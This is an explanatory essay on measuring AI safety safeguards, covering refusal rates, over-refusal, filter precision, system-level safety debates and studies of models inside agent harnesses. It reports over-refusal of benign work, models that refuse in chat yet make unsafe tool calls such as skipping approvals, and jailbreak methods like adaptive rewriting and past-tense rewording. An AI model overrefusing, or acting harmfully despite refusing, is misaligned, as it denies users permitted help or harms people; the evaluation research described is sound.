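# Judging AI safety measures by their effects in deployed systems

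## What does a refusal rate measure?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer written requests with text, code or images. Some requests are dangerous to answer, such as one for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network. The companies that develop these models train them to decline such requests and add filters. When a company reports how well this works, it often gives a refusal rate, the share of a given set of requests that the model declines. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards on Astra, a model with exceptional hacking ability. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

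Those percentages describe behaviour on a test. A safeguard is meant to reduce harm in the world, where attackers, ordinary customers and security staff all use the same product, and a better test score may not lead to less harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It also notes that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks, which partly explains why developers rely on tests.

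### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained program on its own. Most people use it only as part of a deployed system, which also includes its tools, filters, interface, users, operators and surroundings. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the company adds standing safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them.

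A safety intervention is any change meant to reduce harm from an AI system. One kind, safety training, changes how the model itself responds. Developers give the model examples of good answers, have people rate its outputs, and train it towards the highly rated ones. They also write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and train the model to withstand them. This has limits because developers need specific examples of failure to train against, and attackers keep finding new ones.

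Other interventions do not change the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks or redirects some of them. In one design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a slower, more accurate one, which decides whether to refuse. A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sends such requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Under tiered access, a company reserves the riskiest abilities for people it has some reason to trust. With monitoring, the company looks for misuse or misbehaviour while the system runs or afterwards, so that it can stop a task or close an account.

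Astra combines trained refusals, classifiers, tiered access and monitoring. OpenAI expects the combination to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warns that the extra checks can interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer networks.

Refusals are harder to count when a system has several layers of safeguards. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates refusals that the model writes from blocks that the surrounding system imposes. On tasks with text answers, most of GPT-5's refusals were written by the model, while most of Gemini 2.5's were system blocks, so a researcher who counted only written refusals would badly undercount Gemini's. Fallbacks, in which an older model answers instead, are even harder to score. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*,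 one testing firm included the older model's answers in Claude Fable 5's score, while another published two scores, one with those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

### What the rates count

Requests can be harmful or benign, and a system can block them or answer them. That gives four cases.

| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct block | Miss by the safeguard, and a successful attack if the answer really is harmful |
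| **Benign request** | Over-refusal | Ordinary service |

What a refusal rate measures depends on the requests it covers. A high rate is good if a tester uses only harmful requests (the top row of this table) and bad if the tester uses only benign ones (the bottom row). Refusing benign requests is usually called over-refusal, which Anthropic defines as "refusing to respond to benign prompts". On live traffic, the rate covers the whole left-hand column, so it combines correct refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of benign ones.

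A model that handles harmful requests more safely may refuse either more or fewer harmless ones. On a set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. With only a single refusal rate, a reader could not tell these two cases apart.

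The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. It can't be calculated from the refusal rate alone, because a model that refuses 90% of attacks does not necessarily help with the other 10%. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) mainly studies what happens to a model's safety inside an agent, but it also tests several OpenAI models on their own. Each model received 50 harmful chemistry requests three times each, typically asking how to alter a compound to make it more toxic or corrosive. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the time, but its mean attack success rate was only 2.7%, so at least half of its answers were neither a recognisable refusal nor a harmful success.

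Part of the explanation is how the answers were classified. A keyword search identified refusals, while three automated judges, all running on GPT-5.5, decided which answers were harmful. An answer that is incomplete or gets the chemistry wrong can be counted as neither. The published totals don't show what Luna's remaining answers contained. This matters for safety because if a model fails to help an attacker only because it makes technical mistakes, a more capable successor may succeed.

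GPT-5.2, an older model, refused 98.7% of the same requests and had an attack success rate of 1.3%. By refusal rate, it looks more than twice as safe as GPT-6-Luna. But it gave two harmful answers in 150 and GPT-6-Luna gave four, which is a very small difference. GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-6-Luna when an automated attacker kept rewriting each request based on the model's earlier replies. That attack succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-5.2 and 2% with GPT-6-Luna. The researchers ran it only once per model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 54-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

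Harmful answers can also become rarer without any rise in refusals. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted a small model's answers to disguised harmful prompts into harmful answers, coherent refusals, other safe answers and collapsed output, meaning degenerate, useless text. They tried several ways of adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote. One method, intended to strengthen refusal, cut harmful answers from 90.3% to 65.0%, but explicit refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%, and collapsed output rose from 0.3% to 19.0%. Judged by attack success alone, this would look like a safety gain, although much of the drop in harmful answers came from the model producing unusable text.

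### Refusing often and refusing well

A model that refuses a great deal may still refuse the wrong things. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Most were small and are by now old. For each model they measured over-refusal on benign prompts and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that drew an unsafe response. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a test set known for harmless prompts that look alarming:

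| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts with an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion seems too strong, because the result depends largely on one outlier, Airavata. Without it, the paper's OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38, which hints at the trade-off most people would expect, though with so few models it could be chance. The audit does show that a model can refuse two in five innocent requests and still respond unsafely to about one in nine toxic ones.

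The audit also shows how much these rates depend on the test and the judge. Airavata's over-refusal rate was 40.70% on OR-Bench but 1.56% on XSTest, which also includes harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording. Two automated judges' scores correlated almost perfectly for over-refusal (0.990) but much less closely for harmful compliance (0.356). For one Llama model's answers on a third test set, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to the first judge and 1.12% according to the second, though both scored the same answers.

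Whether a request is harmful or benign is itself open to dispute. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the developers of the HaloGuard filter rechecked 1,420 apparent errors in their English-language tests. Of the cases where a filter had apparently missed something harmful, 77% turned out to be mislabeled benign items, such as obvious exaggeration or requests to view public information. Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were mislabeled. The developers had an interest in finding that their product was better than its score, so the 77% figure deserves some caution. But if it is roughly right, a filter tuned to do well on such a test would learn to block harmless requests.

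### Why rare harms change the arithmetic

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones. The filter blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 benign ones, so about 1% of its blocks are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, 99% of its blocks would be correct.

| | Harmful requests | Benign requests | Harmful blocked | Benign blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
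|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split test set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| Live traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |

Statisticians call the last column precision. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks and *f* the share of benign ones that it blocks, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. Raising *d* from 99% to 100% in the example would catch one more harmful request and leave precision at about 1%. For even half of its blocks to be correct, the filter would have to cut its false alarms from one benign request in a hundred to about one in ten thousand.

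An even split of safe and harmful requests is useful in a test set because a random sample of real traffic might contain hardly any harmful ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for safety filters, has a balanced mix of safe and unsafe content. But precision on such a set, meaning the share of flagged items that are actually harmful, is not a forecast of precision in deployment, because it depends on how common harmful requests are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of attacks and lets 99% of benign interactions pass. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If only 0.1% are attacks, it must let 99.9% of benign interactions pass to reach about the same precision.

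*Baszta* (2026), a study of safety filters for Polish, discusses earlier measurements on real user traffic in which perhaps a few percent of inputs were harmful. Qwen3Guard, a filter that covers many kinds of harm, had a precision of 11.4% on that traffic, meaning that only 11.4% of the inputs it flagged were counted as harmful. Another filter, HerBERT-PL-Guard, had a precision of 31.6%. Broad filters can score well on the study's own test sets, one of which is 43.7% harmful and the other entirely harmful. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct under a filter's own rules, which cover subjects such as privacy and elections that the Polish categories leave out. The 11.4% figure therefore probably understates Qwen3Guard's precision under its own rules.

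Even a very low blocking rate on live traffic is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were harmful, which the rate doesn't measure. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest classifiers silently alongside Anthropic's production traffic and found that they flagged 0.05% of it, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation, so far fewer people would be refused. But 0.05% of a million requests is 500, and if only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the flags would fall on benign requests.

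Low precision can still be justified. If one of a hundred blocked requests would have led to a chemical attack, preventing it is worth annoying the other 99 customers. Anthropic openly makes a choice of this kind for Claude Fable 5.1, accepting that its classifiers will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses to get a wider safety margin. Whether such a margin is worth having depends on how much harm each wrong block does and how much each correct one prevents, and judging that requires knowing what people did after they were blocked.

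### After the block

A block may cause a missed detection, in which a person or system fails to notice a real threat or harmful item. Suppose a security analyst at a bank pastes a suspicious script into an AI assistant and asks what it does. The filter misclassifies the question as an attacker's and blocks it. The analyst, short of time, marks the script as harmless, and it steals customers' passwords. The table counts this as one over-refusal, the same as a blocked joke.

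After a refusal, users often find a workaround, such as rewording the request or changing tools. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, one model refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which is the ordinary programming term for stopping it. A programmer could ask how to "stop" the process instead and lose a few seconds. Someone with bad intentions can also reword a request, and if the model complies, the log contains a correct refusal followed by a harmful answer.

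Displaced risk is harm that moves to another product, place, time or group because of an intervention. If a commercial chatbot refuses to help a scammer write fraudulent messages, the scammer might download an open-weight model and write them on a home computer, where the chatbot's company can't see them. The correct refusal raises the company's refusal rate, but its effect on the number of victims depends on how well the open-weight model works as a substitute.

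## Is safety a property of the model or of the system around it?

The scammer who switches to another model is one example of how heavily a model's safety depends on the setting in which people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Critics of safety testing still cite the essay.

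### The argument from context

The essay is mostly about misuse, from fraud and bioterrorism to students who cheat on homework. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model usually doesn't have that context, and an attacker can easily withhold it.
3. A model therefore can't reliably separate misuse from legitimate use. If it refuses on suspicion, it will block harmless requests and still miss harmful ones.
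4. Defences against misuse should therefore sit mainly outside the model.

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious file or link. The email can read like an ordinary office message that mentions an urgent deadline and asks a colleague to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model that drafted the email never received. A developer who wanted a model to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse ordinary emails too. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

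Later experiments support the premise that harm depends on context, although they concern bad advice rather than misuse. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about health and money modelled on Reddit posts. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular person whose profile a health or finance professional had written. The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user. The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people, who might be heavily in debt, chronically ill and isolated. The gap didn't fully close when the question included up to five personal details, as a real user's might.

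The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers didn't validate the judge against human raters, and a judge that has just processed a list of someone's misfortunes might give almost any advice a lower score. But scores fell for all three models and both subjects.

The premise that the model lacks context has weakened since 2024. A chatbot that drafts one email receives very little information, but an agent that builds a fake login page and sends out the link handles the whole attack. But attackers can still divide the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an old car, and in another which of its wires to touch together. Either question could come from someone repairing a car.

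A company could also supply the missing context itself. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identity or institutional affiliation, which is harder to fake than a story typed into a prompt. A virologist with a verified university account could then get answers that an anonymous user couldn't. This suggests the lack of context may not be permanent, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, since the company does the checking outside the model.

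Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally listed intimate images of people who hadn't consented as another exception, but Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether someone consented. They still think that refusing all requests for nudes is a worthwhile trade-off.

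### Where the defences should go

One of the essay's four closing recommendations is to put defences where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Another approach is to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor considered this risk low for open-weight models that find software vulnerabilities and substantial for those that generate intimate images without consent. Their cybersecurity judgement is outdated now that models such as Astra have arrived. The method itself also has a weakness. Bengio and colleagues note that many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

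The other two recommendations concern red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They want red teams to build the best attacks they can, to warn defenders early of what criminals may soon be able to do. They also want outsiders to lead this work. A developer that built an excellent hacking system around its own model might discover a danger it couldn't prevent, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

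The essay is more favorable to monitoring than to refusals. A model deciding whether to refuse has to judge one request at a time, while an analyst who reviews an account afterwards may be able to examine hundreds of requests, and perhaps the finished attack.

### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thinks some safety interventions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. In his view, finding the best place takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

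This criticism is slightly unfair to the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't exclude model-level work. They say that training and red-teaming models are useful, but that defences against misuse must "primarily" be elsewhere. O'Keefe's position still challenges their argument. He can accept that harm depends on context and that the model lacks that context, but he has to reject the inference that defences therefore belong mainly outside the model, since a model that can't tell good requests from bad ones may still be the best place to block both.

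A simple calculation shows when that would be so. Let *p* be the share of requests of some kind that are harmful, *H* the harm that refusing a harmful one prevents, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. Refusing every request of that kind makes sense if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a work email comes from a phisher. Refusing that request would save a victim $1,000, and refusing an honest user would waste $1 worth of their time. Refusing all 10,000 would save $1,000 and cost $9,999, so the model should write the emails. If the harmful request would instead cause $100 million of damage, the model should refuse them all, even though it still can't tell which one is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about nudes.

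So O'Keefe is right that a safeguard can belong in the model even when the model lacks context, but that safeguard may do little good. *H* is the harm that the refusal prevents, and it is close to zero if the attacker can get equally good help elsewhere. Testing the model alone cannot determine *H* or *p*.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and medical devices have long dealt with parts that are safe in one setting and dangerous in another. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call these engineers' approach downstream safety, because it assesses a product in its context of use. They use the term upstream safety for the work AI developers do on general-purpose models before anyone knows what the models will be used for, such as testing whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

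Testing a humanoid robot on its own wouldn't show which safety controls it needs, because those depend on where it works. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

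Downstream analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. Engineers work backwards to the faults that could cause it, and forwards from each part's known faults to their effects. They then add controls so that no single fault can produce the hazard. The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Some standards do let engineers assess a component without knowing its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. To assess one electric car motor this way, they would have had to consider versions of the car with a motor on every wheel, with three motors, and with motors driving only the rear wheels.

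This tradition's worry about common mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time, applies directly to AI safeguards. Suppose a model's trained refusals stop 90% of attacks and a safeguard classifier also stops 90%. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. But if the developer built the classifier from the same model, the same disguised attacks may get past both, and as many as 10% could get through. Testing each safeguard separately would show a 90% success rate in either case.

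*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how components can also produce a bad result together when none of them is obviously broken. In a hypothetical case, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and a third writes a response to the crisis, so a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Auditors who tested only the language model would miss this problem, and those who tested the whole application would find it but wouldn't learn which component to fix. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to study the interactions between components as well as the model.

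McDermid and colleagues don't think that downstream methods can replace upstream ones either. In many industries, engineers aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours. Jailbreaks that succeed tens of percent of the time look very bad by comparison, but how serious they are depends on what the model is used for, which upstream tests mostly leave out. A shipping regulator, on the other hand, can assess an AI system that plans voyages, but has neither the legal powers nor the staff to consider whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. McDermid and colleagues compare such dangers to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines around it, so somebody has to examine the engine itself.

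### What benchmarks leave out

AI developers' main upstream tool is the safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers already knew about, 79% scored safety only as pass or fail, and 68% used single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

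Yu and colleagues also tried to turn refusal rates into estimates of exposure, using the formula

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The prevalence figures came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries and sexual content 5.93%. Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. The formula therefore gives one unrefused self-harm request in about 91,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request in about 111. The paper's own results match the formula only if the prevalence figures for sexual and violent content are swapped, which would give violent content the highest exposure rate. Either way, the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of nearly a thousand. The formula counts every unrefused request as exposure, whatever the answer contained,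 and it is reliable only if real requests resemble the test prompts. Still, most of the difference in exposure comes from how common each kind of request is.

The same team tested chatbots on scenarios involving US teenagers who had attempted suicide. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the researchers' standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the researchers estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times as great, largely because they put ChatGPT's share of teenage users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They didn't observe real teenagers, and the estimate depends on several assumptions about how often teenagers ask for help. But it does show how a model test can be combined with usage data to estimate real harm, which the test alone doesn't measure.

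Bengio and colleagues attribute the evaluation gap partly to benchmarks that don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure, and partly to failures that testers can't anticipate. They cite a study in which models trained to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as other models on benchmarks. They infer from this that some harms surface only in deployment. The study doesn't seem to support that inference, because researchers found these errors by testing the models, and a better benchmark could have caught them too. A medical study they cite is more persuasive, because it found that models with strong benchmark scores still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

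Some benchmark developers have their own doubts about benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. None used published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems. Those in industry instead described using red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, in a process that changed with the product. One developer said a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because AI companies then collect it as training data. Another had published a benchmark and never found out whether anyone used it. Only one of the five regularly updated their benchmark.

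The five developers were recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, so they can't represent a whole industry. They had also worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so the interviews provide little evidence about tests for hacking or biological weapons. And although these developers had given up on fixed, public benchmarks, red-teaming is often a test of the model too.

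Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, go further and would judge AI systems by outcomes, meaning their effects on people and institutions over time. They class refusal rates and benchmark scores as mere outputs. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and argues for independent certification, so they have some interest in finding the existing tests inadequate. Their comparison with other industries is fair, though. US aviation has mandatory incident reporting, and drug regulators collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale, but the US has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures.

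### The case for testing the model

Drug regulators also require trials before a medicine goes on sale, and there are good reasons to test models before release too. Outcomes can be observed only after release, but a developer can run the same prompts on two models under the same conditions before launch and see which handles them better. A test using only 50 chemistry requests showed, without harming anyone, that an automated attacker defeated GPT-5.2 far more often than GPT-6-Luna. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies and governments already rely partly on such tests for major release decisions.

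Critics answer that a perfectly repeatable test can measure the wrong thing and that it becomes less informative with reuse. Developers train on published prompts, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. These are serious problems, but fresh, secret prompts would ease the problem of training on published ones, and developers can test the complete system before launch as well as the model.

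Developers also have control over the model but not over the victim's bank or email provider. They know what to retrain after a bad test result, but they may not be able to tell whether their product contributed to a rise in fraud.

Safety engineers would not accept a developer's lack of control over deployment as a reason to assess only the model. A car manufacturer doesn't control the roads, but still has to show that the car is safe on them. A company that hosts its own model also controls the accounts, filters and monitoring, which make up much of the deployed system. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people believe safety is a model property partly because that would be convenient, since developers would be liable if and only if their model's guarantees failed.

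With an open-weight model, most of the surrounding system disappears. Anyone can run a copy without the developer's filters, and the developer can't monitor it, close an account or recall the model. The developer therefore has to build any protection into the weights before release. This can work to some extent. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective as later defences at stopping attackers from retraining a model for harmful purposes, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

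*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly for hard limits on what models can do that hold even when someone tries to get round them. It proposes setting these limits in the training data, the weights and the system around the model, because each kind of control fails in a different way.

People who care about outcomes can accept all this and still object to the refusal rate, because attackers can strip the trained refusals from an open-weight model. The rate at release is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker will get. A more useful test is to remove the safeguards deliberately and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI ran such tests on its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. The harm that a release adds also depends on which other models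 are available, and on defences that work against all of them. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whichever model the customer used.

For catastrophic harms, waiting for outcomes would be reckless and not very informative. If AI-assisted pandemics happen independently and at a constant rate, ten years without one is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of about 0.3 a year. A safeguard that cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 a year would be very valuable, but its effect could take decades to show up in the record. Developers therefore have to act on weaker evidence. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued a year earlier that the information needed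 to make such a weapon was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. The tests didn't disprove this argument, but they made it harder to rely on.

Evaluators can judge a safeguard by its effects without waiting for a disaster. Safety engineers analyse hazards in context before a product goes into service, and researchers can run trials on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. McDermid and colleagues discuss Google DeepMind's safety framework, which at one level calls for keeping incidents below a set number. With biological weapons, any number above zero is too many, so they propose counting an incident whenever a safeguard is triggered, since several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was hurt. A developer could then set a target and learn from near misses. Because real attacks are rare, most of those incidents would probably be false alarms, and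 someone would have to investigate them to find the few that weren't.

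## Does a model's safe behaviour carry over when it is built into an agent?

Testing the complete system matters even more when that system can act. A chatbot asked to move $2,000 out of a company account will reply in writing, but an AI agent may make the transfer. An agent is a model connected to a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it work through a task in many steps.

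The model inside an agent still only produces text. At each step, the harness sends it the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then writes either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the values to use, for example to transfer $2,000 to account B. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the record. The record can also include web pages from a search, notes from earlier tasks and messages from other agents, which a tester would not have seen when testing the model in a chat window.

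Safety training has mostly taught models to decline harmful requests in conversation. A model trained this way may have learned something general about harmful tasks, in which case it should also avoid harmful tool calls. Or it may have learned only how to reply when a chat message looks dangerous. A chat test can't distinguish the two, because the model would refuse in either case.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

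In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested how far chat refusals carry over to tool calls. They used five open-weight models, none of them recent, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote each harmful request in three versions: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one that added jailbreak-style pressure to the tool version. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools could, for example, wire money, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a call was unsafe. One rule flagged any call that left out a required approval number or replaced it with an instruction to skip approval.

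These are the results for the version with tools and no added pressure:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on the other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

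The third column is the paper's main measure. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its published rates. If the models never made unsafe calls on requests they had refused in chat, the third column would be all zeros. If refusing in chat made no difference to their actions, the last two columns would match. The results fall in between. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat as on one it hadn't. For Qwen, the refusal made little difference.

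Command R had the lowest rates, but mainly because it seldom used its tools. It made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the wording changed too. The versions with tools named the tool to use, which may have made a harmful request look like routine office work. The results still show that a refusal in chat doesn't reliably predict how the same model will handle a similar request in an agent.

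Safety reminders in the system's standing instructions narrowed the gap for some models. On requests that the models had refused in chat, the reminders cut the rate of unsafe calls from 25% under neutral instructions to 3% for Gemma, and from 37% to 11% for Llama. Mistral's rate fell only from 25% to 23%, and Qwen's was still 39% with the reminders.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over harmful chat requests and over benign ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Earlier work had found that adding such a direction to a chat model's activity makes it refuse more, and removing it makes it refuse less. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available. In all five, weaker activity predicted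 unsafe tool calls fairly well. Given one safe run and one unsafe run, choosing the one with weaker activity would identify the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time.

Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model. It did this mostly by stopping the model from using any tool, rather than by making it choose a safer action. Raising the signal further eliminated nearly all unsafe calls, but it also suppressed benign calls or degraded the model's output, much as one attempt to strengthen refusals in *REINS* did. The direction may not be quite what its name suggests, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. It looks more useful as a warning signal for a monitor than as a way to control an agent.

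### One model in five harnesses

Newer commercial models can also behave differently inside an agent. Lee and colleagues put four OpenAI models into five harnesses built for scientific work. They sent the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to each combination and to the models alone, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the previous one. Each of these direct requests counted as a successful attack if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. The researchers also repeated the attack with automated rewriting, labelled "adaptive" in the table below.

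The table gives the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, when three of the models moved into a harness:

| Harness | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-6-Luna, direct | GPT-5.2, adaptive | GPT-5.5, adaptive | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | −2 | −20 | +58 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | 0 | +20 | +58 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | 0 | +20 | +54 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | −2 | +6 | +52 | +28 |
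| DrugAgent | +70 | 0 | +2 | +36 | +6 |

The largest change came from DrugAgent, which raised GPT-5.2's attack success rate on direct requests from 2% to 72% without any jailbreak. GPT-5.2 on its own had refused nearly all of the harmful requests, so it must have refused far fewer of them inside DrugAgent. Part of the increase may also have come from the harness making the model better at chemistry, so that bad answers became dangerous ones. Biomni, for example, raised GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 70%.

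A harness can even reverse the ranking of two models. When the models were tested on their own, the adaptive attack succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 56% of the time against GPT-5.2. Inside the CACTUS harness, GPT-5.5 was the more vulnerable model, at 60% compared with 36%. GPT-5.5 still did better in the other four harnesses, but its lead shrank from 54 percentage points to between 8 and 20. Each combination was run only once, so the smaller of these differences could be due to chance.

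Harnesses can also make attacks less successful. When the researchers rewrote the requests in the past tense, a known way of getting round refusals, CACTUS reduced attack success for all four models, by 6 to 14 points. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or coordinating software changes, and testing the model on its own for comparison. Without that comparison, a tester can't tell whether a weakness came from the model or from the harness.

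Much smaller additions can also change test results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, August 2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant's answers on the ChatGPT website with its answers through the programming interface that developers use. The researchers tested both with web search on and off, and asked each of 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety three times in each condition.

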